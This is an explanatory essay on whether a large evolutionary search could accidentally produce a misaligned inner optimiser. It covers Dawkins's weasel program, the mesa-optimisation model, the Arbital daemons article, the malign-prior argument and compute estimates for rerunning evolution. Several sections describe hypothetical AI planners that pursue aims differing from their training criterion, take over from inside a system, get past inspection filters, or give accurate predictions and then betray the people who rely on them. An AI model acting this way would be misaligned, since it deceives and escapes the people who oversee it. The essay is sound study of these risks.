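# Could a very large evolutionary search produce a dangerous optimiser by accident?

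## What is an evolutionary search, and when does it contain an optimiser?

An evolutionary search is a computer procedure that repeatedly varies a population of candidates, tests them, and copies the more successful ones. A candidate can be anything a computer can store and alter, such as the shape of an aircraft part, the settings of a robot's controller, or a whole program. Biological evolution follows the same pattern without a programmer, and it produced humans, who plan ahead and pursue their own aims. Some writers infer from this that a big enough search could produce a capable planner without anyone designing it or choosing its aims, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. The inference depends on a few terms, especially "optimiser", that different authors use in different ways.

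### One cycle of the search

Suppose an engineer wants a program that steers a simulated robot through a maze. She starts with a population of 1,000 programs with random settings. Each program drives the robot for a minute and is scored on how close the robot gets to the exit. The computer discards the 900 programs with the lowest scores (selection) and makes ten copies of each of the other 100, randomly changing a few settings in each copy (mutation). Many systems also combine parts of two parents. The 1,000 copies form the next generation, which is then scored in the same way.

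Fitness is whatever determines which candidates get copied. In the maze it is a number the engineer defined, while in a pond it is just success at leaving offspring. No step in the cycle specifies how the robot should take a corner.

Improvements accumulate over generations only if offspring resemble their parents and traits affect how many offspring an individual leaves. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrates this with clouds in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). A cloud can break up into daughter clouds, but a daughter resembles its parent no more than it resembles any other cloud, and a cloud's shape doesn't affect how many daughters it leaves. Chance may produce a cloud that looks like a weasel, but no lineage of clouds will become steadily more weasel-like.

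### Dawkins's sentence

The same book contains the standard demonstration of how much the cycle adds to chance. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be any of 27 symbols, the capital letters and the space, so a random string of that length has one chance in 27^28, or about one in 10^40, of matching the line. A machine that checked a billion billion random strings every second would need about 380 trillion years on average, roughly 27,000 times the age of the universe.

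Dawkins then changed the procedure so that his program started from one random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, picked the copy that most resembled the target, however slightly, and bred the next generation from it. After 30 generations the string read METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL. The program reached the target in generation 43, and two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour in a slow programming language, and a rewritten version took 11 seconds. Dawkins calls this method cumulative selection, because each small gain becomes the starting point for the next. He calls the monkey's method single-step selection, because every try starts afresh.

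Cumulative selection is enormously stronger than chance, but Dawkins's program works only because every partial match scores. A burglar facing a lock with 28 dials of 27 positions each needs at most 27 × 28 = 756 tries if the lock clicks whenever a single dial is right, but up to about 10^40 if it clicks only when all of them are. If the program had given credit only for the complete sentence, all the wrong strings would have tied, the choice among them would have been random, and the search would have been no better than a monkey typing at random.

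Dawkins himself warned that the model is misleading in another way. It selects in each generation for likeness to a distant, fixed target, whereas natural selection has no target and favours only what helps an organism survive and reproduce at the time. So if a complicated organ evolved, its intermediate forms must have been useful in their own right.

### How hard a search pushes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed a way to measure such feats in bits. The method ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. The number of bits is the number of times the whole space must be halved to reach that fraction. Hitting one string out of 27^28 is about 133 bits.

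Optimisation pressure here means how strongly a search narrows down its candidates. It increases with the number of candidates tried and the strictness of selection. Keeping the better half of a population supplies at most one bit per generation, so a search that did this could not reliably reach Dawkins's sentence in under 133 generations. Keeping only the best of eight supplies at most three bits. To finish in 43 generations, his program needed slightly more than three bits per generation, and therefore at least about nine copies in each. These figures are upper limits, and a search whose scoring rule can't tell good candidates from bad ones gains nothing from selection, however many it tries.

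### Processes that optimise and products that optimise

The finished sentence, like most things a search produces, is the result of optimisation but does no optimising itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but the optimising was done earlier, by the person who looked through possible designs for one that would work. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how its behaviour looks from outside.

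Natural selection optimises, and some of its products, animals that plan, optimise too. They are inner optimisers, meaning optimisers produced by another search. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimiser a "mesa-optimiser", from the Greek for "below". An older word is "daemon". *Optimization daemons*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes how heavy optimisation pressure "crystallizes" a system into an optimiser, and treats humans as the daemons of natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to retire that word because it makes an inner optimiser sound like a person.

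Between the bottle cap and the human lies a long gradation, and three animate cases mark it out.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* describes how the cell compares the current concentration of an attractant with the concentration a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps swimming straight. Otherwise it tumbles into a roughly random new direction. The result is a random walk biased towards higher concentrations. Nothing in the cell compares possible routes, although its behaviour looks purposeful and works across a wide range of concentrations. The cell follows a rule that natural selection found by searching over very many generations.

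New Caledonian crows, which use tools in the wild, are a harder case. In the experiments of *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, a crow had to use a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, ignore another tube that held a useless second stick, and then use the stone to release food from a platform. The researchers placed each stage out of sight of the others to test a rival explanation, that the bird plans nothing and simply reacts to whatever is in front of it, with one step triggering the next. The crows succeeded, and *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, takes this as evidence that they can plan up to three steps ahead. In a separate study, *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four birds chose their tool according to which apparatus they had earlier watched someone set up.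 The sample was tiny because only four of the nine birds had got through the initial training. A crow is probably a modest inner optimiser, but it took careful experiments to support even that conclusion, because behaviour alone seldom shows what internal process produced it.

Humans are almost certainly optimisers. They compare plans for situations that none of their ancestors met, and they build computers. Some also choose not to have children, pursuing their own aims at the expense of the reproductive success that natural selection shaped them for.

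Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this definition covers only systems that try out explicit options. It leaves out powerful controllers, such as a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world and steers by formula. He suspects that systems become agent-like somewhere short of internal search, and that a controller with no internal search could still push the world hard in a bad direction. Hubinger conceded in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define. The objection is fair, since even a virus can do great harm without planning. Still, the narrower definition suits the present question because a system that searches among plans can find its way round an obstacle the first time it meets one, whereas a fixed rule changes only through further rounds of selection. Demski agrees that planned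 deception, at least, is a worry about systems that plan.

### When the inner search pays

Most evolutionary searches can succeed without producing an inner optimiser. For example, simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a search for a good player can stop at those rules. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when an inner optimiser helps. Suppose the outer search has P bits of optimisation to divide among N situations, each of which requires different behaviour. If it uses all P bits on ready-made responses, each situation gets P/N bits. If it instead uses f of those bits to build an inner search that adds x new bits in whatever situation arises, each situation gets (P − f)/N + x bits, which is more than P/N whenever N exceeds f/x.

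Suppose, using invented numbers, that P = 1,000, f = 400 and x = 20. With 10 situations, the ready-made responses provide more optimisation than the inner search, 100 bits against 80. With 100 situations, the inner search provides more, 26 bits against 10. The more varied the world, the better the inner search does relative to ready-made responses. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' contrast between plants, which rely on fairly simple fixed responses, and animals with nervous systems.

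The model leaves out whether the outer search can reach an inner optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. A search that moves by small changes needs a path on which nearly every step improves the score, and they note that a large part of a planning algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any gain. If half a planner scores no better than none, the search may be unable to reach an inner optimiser even when one is the best candidate in the whole space.

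### Breeders and ecosystems

Who decides which candidates get copied matters a great deal for what follows. In the breeder setting, people set the fitness criterion and control the copying. Examples are dog breeding, the maze robot, Dawkins's sentence, and another program in his book, which draws branching figures from nine numerical "genes" and lets a person choose which figure to breed from next. In the ecosystem setting, candidates copy themselves, and success at spreading is the only criterion. Examples are the living world and Tierra, a 1991 system in which self-copying programs compete inside a shared computer memory and parasites soon evolve.

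Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, similarly distinguish directed search, where the score directly measures what the experimenter wants, from open-ended search, where it often does not. A researcher who wants an ecosystem to produce intelligence, for example, rewards survival and reproduction and hopes that intelligence will be among the results. Ecoffet and colleagues expect this indirectness to make the outcome harder to control. The difference is one of degree, though, because whoever runs a digital ecosystem still owns the computer, sets its memory size and the rate of copying errors, and can switch it off.

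### Gradient descent

Developers rarely train today's neural networks by evolution. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the standard way to set them is gradient descent. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect that error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process, often millions of times. An evolutionary search instead makes random changes and tests which ones help. Gradient descent requires the error to vary smoothly with the parameters, while evolution needs only a way of telling better candidates from worse. Hubinger and colleagues class both as local search, since both make small changes to what they already have, and either could in principle produce an inner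 optimiser.

### Counting computation

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as one multiplication. Total computation is measured in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second, but many authors write "FLOPS" for either. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day and 3 × 10^22 in a year.

The compute an evolutionary search needs is roughly the number of generations, times the number of candidates in each, times the compute needed to test one candidate. If a minute in the simulated maze takes 10^9 FLOP, then testing 1,000 programs in each of 1,000 generations takes 10^15 FLOP, which that machine can do in one second. Testing is usually what makes the total large, since a richer simulated world takes more compute for every candidate in every generation. Estimates for very large searches are so rough that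 people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. 10^28 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 1,000, so an error of a factor of two makes little difference to the comparison.

### "Unintended" and "catastrophic"

An optimiser can be "unintended" in two ways. In the first, nobody wanted an optimiser, but an engineer who asked for a good maze program got one that plans. Hubinger and colleagues call this unintended optimization. In the second, the makers wanted a capable planner and got one, but its aims differ from those they had in mind. A team that set out to evolve intelligence could have only the second kind of accident.

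"Catastrophic" means harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This is far worse than a ruined experiment or a crashed data centre, and very few optimisers could cause it. A crow could not, and neither could a program that plans brilliantly inside a simulated maze, if it knows nothing of the outside world and cannot act there.

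## How does the argument run, and to which searches does it apply?

The argument that a search could produce a dangerous planner developed from an observation about people and their genes. Its first versions were about AI that engineers build on purpose, and writers later extended it to searches that might produce a planner by accident.

### Where the argument came from

On 31 December 2003 the computer engineer Wei Dai sent a message headed "'friendly' humans?" to SL4, an email list for people interested in superhuman AI. He later republished it in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai asked why people do not reliably act to spread their genes. He argued that inborn desires, and philosophies learned in childhood that gave people reasons to have children, had once kept human behaviour in line with reproduction. Birth control then made it easy to get round the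 desires, and from the printing press onwards rival ideas spread too fast for genes or the old philosophies to keep up. Whole societies now have too few births to replace themselves, despite unprecedented wealth. Dai expected a superintelligence to get round built-in desires and constraints just as easily. He thought it might also find the reasons we give it for being friendly to humans as silly as many people now find the divine command to fill the earth.

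Dai proposed keeping such a machine from exchanging ideas with others, especially about philosophy. He now thinks the post has aged well except for its last paragraph, which contains this remedy. The post contributes the worry that a process can shape a thinking being for one result over a very long time, and the being can still pursue other aims. It does not discuss a computer search that produces a mind by accident.

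Eliezer Yudkowsky connected this worry to computer evolution. His 2001 essay *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* already had a section titled "Directed Evolution in Goal Systems". In *Can friendly AI evolve?*, the investor Steve Jurvetson asked whether anyone could evolve an intelligence without also evolving a survival instinct, and he posted Yudkowsky's answer on his blog: "Evolving Friendly AI looks impossible". Natural selection has a single criterion, genetic fitness, yet humans ended up with hundreds of drives, none of which matches it exactly, because selection favoured whatever drives happened to go along with reproduction in the ancestral environment. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that the criterion "was not faithfully transmitted" to the brains that evolution made. He held that every search which selects by correlation has this fault, including evolution that people direct.

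The Arbital article on daemons came later, probably in 2016 according to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. It extends the point from natural selection to any heavy optimisation, including an advanced AI's optimisation of its own components. In its example, an AI tunes one of its internal parts so hard that the part becomes a planner and takes over, pursuing something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. The blogger asksathvik quotes a summary of the idea in *AI systems as Optimization daemons*. According to this summary, putting enough computing power into optimising a "Turing-general policy" (a candidate that could in principle run any program), and scoring it purely by results, produces a new optimiser that probably doesn't share the scoring criterion.

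In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues turned this into an account of when inner optimisers should appear and what they would aim at. They treat evolution more cautiously than their paper's reputation suggests. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but concede that the comparison won't survive intense scrutiny. They also say that the conditions that lead a learning algorithm to find an inner optimiser are very poorly understood.

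### The argument in five premises

None of these works sets the whole argument out for a large evolutionary search. Put together, it runs like this:

1. If a search covers a general enough space of candidates and applies enough optimisation pressure, it finds an optimiser.
2. Selection tests how candidates behave. It doesn't test the aims behind the behaviour.
3. The optimiser's aims can therefore differ from the fitness criterion, and from what the makers wanted.
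4. The optimiser gains some means of affecting the world outside the search.
5. Its effect on the world is catastrophic.

The claim that selection tests only behaviour is close to a plain description of how such searches work. Hubinger and colleagues write it as two nested maximisations. With "outer" for the search and "inner" for its product, they are:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_outer(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_inner(π | θ)]

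Here θ is a candidate's settings, π_θ is the behaviour those settings produce, and E is the average over the tests. The outer search picks the settings whose behaviour scores best on the outer objective. The inner objective affects the choice only through the behaviour it produces.

The argument uses the example of a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can light it. Fitness depends only on the lamp. One candidate aims at light and another aims at pressing buttons. Both press the button as often as they can, so they score the same and the search can't distinguish them. The reward arrives only after the delay, so someone who studied the timing could work out that it comes from the lamp. The search would still favour neither candidate, because the score doesn't measure what a candidate aims at. If the wire between the button and the lamp were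 cut, the candidate aiming at light would no longer have a reason to press the button, but the other still would.

This shows only that aims *can* differ. The argument as a whole depends on the stronger, disputed claim that they are likely to differ by enough to matter.

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, also replied to Jurvetson, and he raised a different doubt about the claim that search finds an optimiser. He objected that people slide from "intelligence" to "an intelligence", when intelligence is a property, like strength or efficiency. His example was the biosphere, which has produced molecular machinery and flying predators that hunt by sight, yet seems to have no desires, even for its own preservation. Perhaps, then, a big search could yield great problem-solving ability without producing a planner. Drexler is right that ability needn't come from a single agent,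 but the biosphere is an awkward example for him because it did eventually produce billions of agents. He also said he wasn't dismissing the standard danger scenarios.

Because every premise has to hold, moderate doubts about each can make the conclusion unlikely. This calculation leaves out the claim about behaviour, which is nearly certain, and uses the stronger form of the claim about aims. If each of the four remaining premises has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 66% likely. At 50% each, it is about 6% likely. People who find every step plausible can therefore still differ by about a factor of ten in how likely they think the conclusion is.

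### Why selection might favour a planner

The toy model of the previous section compared ready-made responses with an inner search of one fixed strength. In the full model of Hubinger and colleagues, the outer search also settles how strong the inner search should be:

x\* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x)) / N + x]

As before, P is the outer search's total optimisation in bits, N is the number of situations, and x is the number of bits the inner search adds in each. P should grow roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The optimisation needed to build the inner search was a fixed number before, but is now f(x), which depends on the inner search's strength.

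The paper does not specify f. If, for example, f(x) = x², an inner search twice as strong takes four times as many bits to build. With P at 10,000 bits, the best strength is N/2, as long as building an inner search that strong takes no more than 10,000 bits.

| Situations (N) | Best strength of inner search | Cost of building it | Tuning left per situation | Total per situation | Total with no inner search |
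|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 situations, the inner search is barely worth having. With 200 or more, it takes the whole budget, and with 1,000 it does ten times as well as a list of ready-made responses.

Now suppose that the first 1,000 bits used for building bring no benefit, because a half-built planner can't plan. The best choice then changes less smoothly. With up to 63 situations, it is to have no inner search, and at 64 it jumps straight to an inner search of 32 bits. A local search may never make that jump, which is the problem of reachability again. An outer search with fewer than 1,000 bits available can't build a planner, however varied its world is. The amount of pressure and the route to the planner therefore matter,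 as well as how useful the planner would be.

Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy with many questionable simplifications. Its result depends mostly on the assumption that every situation needs entirely different behaviour, but real situations overlap. The bacterium's rule of swimming on while things improve works across a huge range of surroundings, so the optimisation that went into that rule helps in all of them at once and doesn't need to be divided by N. The more the situations have in common, the longer simple rules can compete with planning. The model makes it plausible that variety favours planners, but it can't be used to work out how much variety is enough.

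Other features of a search push in one direction or the other, and several of them bear on evolution in particular.

One factor is how the search encodes its candidates. Writing out the solution to a long, complicated maze turn by turn can take many lines, while a general procedure for solving mazes is fairly short. A search biased toward short programs could therefore find a solver for all mazes even if it trained on only one. Evolution has this kind of bias because selection acts on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and contrast it with the usual training of neural networks, which adjusts each parameter directly. An evolutionary search would have the funnel if its genomes were compact recipes for growing a network, but not if it mutated the network's parameters themselves.

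Limits on running time have the opposite effect. Planning means computing at the moment of action, so a search that penalises slow candidates favours responses worked out in advance. Memory loosens this limit, since a candidate that can store intermediate results can spread its planning over many steps. The one-minute limit in the maze example also capped how much a candidate could gain from inner search. Anyone trying to run billions of tests would naturally choose short ones that need little computation, and such tests make planners less likely.

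Including people in the environment may also make an optimiser more likely to emerge. Humans often act as optimisers, so a candidate that has to predict them may need some machinery for reasoning about plans, which it could reuse to make its own. But simulating worlds full of people takes a lot of computation, and a search for good wing shapes doesn't require it.

### Four conditions, any of which would avert the problem

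The Arbital article lists four conditions and calls for at least one to hold wherever optimisation takes place. An evolutionary search could meet two of them, but the other two assume that the searcher is an AI that understands what it is doing.

*The pressure is too weak to produce a daemon, and people know this reliably.* The article, from about 2016, said the pressure was too weak in all the systems of its day, but it did not claim that anyone knew this. It is hard to know because no theory predicts how many bits it takes for planners to appear, and a run of harmless results doesn't settle the matter. As in the worked example above, a search can find only simple rules for a long time and then find a planner after one more increase in budget or variety.

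*The space of candidates cannot contain a daemon.* Under this condition, the candidates are neither "Turing-complete", meaning able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, nor general in some other way, so no amount of optimisation pressure can find a planner among them. The article's example is a neural network with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, which would "probably" never produce a daemon however hard anyone optimised it. Hubinger and colleagues give the clearer example of a table that is never an optimiser because it only looks up a separate stored answer for each possible input. This is the most dependable of the four conditions because people can check it before the search starts, but it rules out useful candidates along with dangerous ones.

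*The searcher understands optimisation well enough to avoid creating outside reasoners.* An evolutionary search has no understanding, so the nearest equivalent is a team that inspects candidates and discards the planners. The article warns that if a rule excludes one type of daemon, the search may find the most similar type that the rule doesn't cover. The filter then becomes part of the fitness criterion, and the search favours candidates that get past it.

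*The searcher creates only agents that share its goals and its safety properties*, for instance agents that the same shutdown button can stop. An evolutionary search would have to select for aims directly to do this, but with the lamp and the button, the score depends on behaviour.

Weak pressure, a restricted space or a good filter would each defeat the claim that the search finds an optimiser. Shared goals would defeat the claim that the optimiser's aims go wrong. The list omits the steps between a misaligned optimiser and a catastrophe, but an optimiser with terrible aims also does no harm if it never influences anything outside its maze. The omission makes sense when planners arise among an AI's own components, because those components are already part of a system that acts. For a search on a separate computer, the list needs a fifth condition, that nothing the search produces has much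 effect on the world.

### What unlimited computation would find

One way to test the argument is to push both generality and pressure to their limits and see whether danger follows. Theorists have described such a limit exactly. *Solomonoff induction* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an ideal predictor that takes every computable way of assigning probabilities to future data, weights each one by its simplicity, and adjusts the weights according to how well each fits the data seen so far. In a common version, each possible program starts with a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are called the Solomonoff prior, or the universal prior. Nobody could run this method, because it needs infinite computing power, and it isn't an evolutionary search, because it has no mutation or offspring. But its programs include every planner that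 any computer search could find.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a predictor would fall partly under the control of scheming reasoners. Mark Xu (2020) sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours. If such a universe runs for long enough, evolution inside it may produce beings with preferences. Those beings could work out that their universe has simple laws, that it therefore carries weight in the prior, and that somebody in another universe might be using the prior to make decisions. They would look for the places where a short program would most naturally read data and write accurate predictions there, which would raise their program's weight. Then, when a decision they cared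 about came up, they would write a false prediction.

Simulating an alien civilisation could be the simplest way to predict, say, what a person types next. Xu explains why with an invented programming language in which programmers must write every character ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in that language is to call a built-in command that runs ordinary code, and give it the program in that form. Similarly, the shortest solution to a problem can involve running a second system, and any safety properties the first one had don't carry over.

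Xu also estimates that the rules of the Game of Life would take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life 8, and the instruction that reads out the data 2. He takes 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for the total. The observations behind an important decision would come to at least a million bytes, so any program that fits them must be very long anyway, and the simulated universe would be a tiny part of it. The figure for the starting pattern is close to a guess. Xu bases it on a 10-cell pattern that can grow for ever, but endless growth is far simpler than intelligent life.

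The argument faces serious objections. People who live in a simulated universe can't see which of their cells the program reads, or whether it outputs the values unchanged or reversed. Xu answers that outputting a cell's value unchanged takes a slightly shorter program than reversing it, and that the inhabitants could send their message through many likely places at once. This answer is weak, because whether the unchanged output really takes a shorter program depends on the details of the programming language. A second objection is that the inhabitants would need to simulate other universes to find out which decisions to influence, and they might prefer to use their computing power for something they enjoy. Xu regards that as an open empirical question.

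Xu's answer to another objection matters more for evolution. He argues that a program which predicts well and then betrays needn't be longer than one which simply predicts well, and so needn't carry less weight. The program contains only the laws of a universe and a starting pattern, and the inhabitants come up with the betrayal themselves. Similarly, an evolved planner's genome needn't contain a treacherous plan for the planner to form one.

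The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that no computer can calculate the universal prior. The reasoners inside the programs are themselves running on computers, so strictly speaking they can't use it or simulate anyone else using it. Cole Wyeth takes Christiano's argument more seriously than he once did in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), though with many reservations. A comment on *Changing my mind* suggests avoiding the computability problem by considering only programs up to some length N that finish within some time T, since this limited version keeps the main properties of the original. David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument leads to the same conclusion without relying on the universal prior.

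Christiano's argument is weak evidence about an evolutionary search that someone might actually run, because the universal prior penalises programs for length but not for running time. A program that simulates a universe for trillions of years before its first useful output keeps its full weight. In an evolutionary search, the same program would never finish its test, and the computer would discard it because it had produced nothing. Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on length to favour inner optimisers and penalties on time to disfavour them, and the universal prior favours inner optimisers as strongly as a method can. The argument therefore supports only a limited conclusion, that a fully general space contains dangerous candidates before anyone searches it, and selecting only for predictive success and short length cannot separate them from the safe ones.

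The argument also depends on somebody acting on the output. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of people who ask the predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and then let the answer influence what they do. If nobody read the answer, the simulated schemers would have nothing to gain by falsifying it.

### Exhaustive searches that look harmless

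Unlimited computation doesn't always lead to trouble. Suppose a chemist has an infinitely fast computer that can simulate atoms exactly. She uses it to test every arrangement of up to 100 atoms and keep the smallest one that works as an OR gate, a component that gives a signal when at least one of its two inputs does.

The pressure here is enormous. Even with identical atoms confined to a grid of 1,000 positions, there are about 6 × 10^139 ways to place 100 of them. Picking out one arrangement takes about 464 bits, three and a half times as many as Dawkins's sentence. But 100 atoms are far too few to build a computer that could run a scheming program, so the search can't find a planner, however much pressure it applies. If arrangements could be any size, the same search could find a gate with a computer inside it, and an AI running on that computer.

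The danger depends on how a search tests its candidates as well as on how many it tests. The chemist simulates each molecule in a vacuum, or in a fixed mixture of nitrogen and oxygen. One of the molecules may be a drug that would make people careless about dangerous technology, but this effect gives it no advantage in the search, because the simulation contains no people. If the computer instead scored each molecule by simulating what happened to the world after its discovery, molecules with powerful effects on people could win because of those effects.

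These cases show that the first premise can't be true of search in general. Enough selection pressure is dangerous only if the search space contains planners. But the cases give no reassurance about a project to evolve general intelligence, which needs a search space that contains planners.

### Demons that depend on a flawed search

John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) describes a different hazard, which arises because a local search can miss a far better option behind a small barrier. Wentworth worries that something within the search process may come to control such barriers.

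His main example is chemistry. A mixture of chemicals drifts by small random changes towards states with less free energy (roughly, the energy available to do work), but barriers between the states slow the drift. Long ago, some molecules happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves. The copies did the same, and this led to life. Natural selection thus began as a by-product of the drift, but it often works against it, because living things store free energy for later use.

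Genes provide another example. Chance normally decides which version of a gene each offspring inherits, but some genes raise their own odds of being inherited. A gene that leads to more sons can spread even though it makes the population more and more male, until the species dies out. A reader pointed out that this works when the gene is on the Y chromosome, which only males carry.

A cell or a selfish gene makes no plans, so most of Wentworth's demons aren't optimisers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. In the comments on *Demons in Imperfect Search*, readers asked Wentworth how a demon differs from an ordinary dead end. One cited EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that discovered its own rules of thumb. One rule listed itself as the creator of other useful rules, and the program then used it more often. The reader bet that EURISKO would have stayed stuck on that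 trick however long it ran, and never produced a superintelligence. Wentworth answered that a demon needs a continuing competition, in which traps that steer the search better displace traps that steer it worse. He doesn't know which measurable properties of a problem allow such a competition to start. He suspects that it can't start where the landscape of scores is just noise, because a feature that steers the search now wouldn't help predict what comes next.

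Wentworth expects this problem in any imperfect optimiser. An exhaustive search has no blind spots to exploit, because it examines every candidate regardless of the barriers between them. More computation should therefore reduce this hazard if people use it to search more thoroughly, whereas Christiano's schemers appear only when the search covers everything. A large evolutionary search is too limited to reach programs that simulate universes, but its dependence on small steps leaves it open to traps.

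How open a search is to this depends on who does the copying. In the breeder setting, the programmer writes the code that copies candidates and mixes the parents' traits, so candidates that can't alter that code can't interfere with the copying. In an ecosystem, the candidates copy themselves, so a program gains directly by interfering with its rivals' copying. Another of Wentworth's readers noted a further safeguard for searches on a computer: the operators can go back to a saved copy or start again, so they lose only computing time to a trap, whereas an attacker in the physical world can take resources and use them to grow. That holds as long as the operators notice the trap and the search has no resources of its own to lose.

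### Which searches the argument covers

Whether the argument applies to a particular search depends on whether the search space is general enough to contain a planner, how much pressure the search applies, and what people do with the result. The searches discussed so far differ widely on all three.

| Search | Can the space contain a capable planner? | Pressure | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
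| Dawkins's sentence | No, it contains only strings of 28 characters | About 133 bits | Someone reads it |
| OR gates of up to 100 atoms | No, a computer needs far more atoms | About 464 bits on the grid above | A chemist builds a gate |
| Programs for the maze robot | Yes, if the programs are general and large enough | At most about 3,300 bits over 1,000 generations | A robot moves in a simulation |
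| A digital ecosystem of self-copying programs | Yes, with a general instruction set and enough memory | Depends on its size and running time | Study, or work in the outside world |
| The universal prior | Yes, it contains every program | Unlimited | People act on its predictions |

The maze search keeps the best tenth of its programs, which supplies at most 3.3 bits per generation, so its upper limit is far above the pressure in the search for a gate. That limit alone doesn't show that the maze search is more dangerous, because pressure helps produce a planner only while planning still improves the score. Most of those bits may have no effect, since the score no longer separates the surviving programs once they all reach the exit.

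Generality is also a matter of degree. A space of very short programs may be general in the mathematical sense but still too small to contain a capable planner. Nobody knows how long the shortest capable planner is, so a small space may be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

Using the result of a search includes releasing an evolved program into the world, following its advice, building a device it designed, or connecting the simulation to a network while the search is still running. An evolved planner could be harmless in a sealed simulation but dangerous if it managed a power grid.

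Engineers who want a better wing or a better gate can avoid the problem by searching a space that contains no planners. A team trying to evolve intelligence can't do this, because a space without planners would contain nothing it wants. It can only limit the selection pressure, which it has every reason to increase, and be careful about what it lets out of the computer.

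## How much computation would such a search need?

The only precedent for evolving a human-level planner is human evolution. Forecasters call an estimate of the computation needed to repeat it an evolution anchor. The best-known anchor is about 10^41 FLOP, some 200 trillion times the computation used in the largest known AI training run. Others are many orders of magnitude higher, mostly because they assume a more detailed simulation of neurons or their surroundings.

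### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of intelligence in one year. They counted only organisms with nervous systems, which first appeared less than a billion years ago. Engineers can use electricity, so they don't need to reinvent the molecules that cells use to handle energy, though molecular evolution may have accounted for much of all natural selection. Spanning only organisms with nervous systems also excludes the most numerous organisms, since the world contains 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells but only about 10^19 insects.

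Testing a candidate's intelligence plausibly requires running its brain while it develops and learns, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals. They give each of the 10^19 insects the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles and mammals, for a total of 10^25. Humans add very little to this total because there were fewer than ten million people before farming, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

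A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the rerun covers about 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds. The computation needed for each neuron-second depends on the model of the neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, and multi-compartment models add detail by treating parts of the cell separately. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs.

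| Neuron model | FLOP per second per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multi-compartment | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

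The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats it. Running at those rates for a year would take roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The upper end follows from the paper's inputs, but the lower end doesn't, because even the least demanding neuron model in the paper needs 10^34 FLOP per second, a thousand times the printed minimum. The low end should probably be a total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

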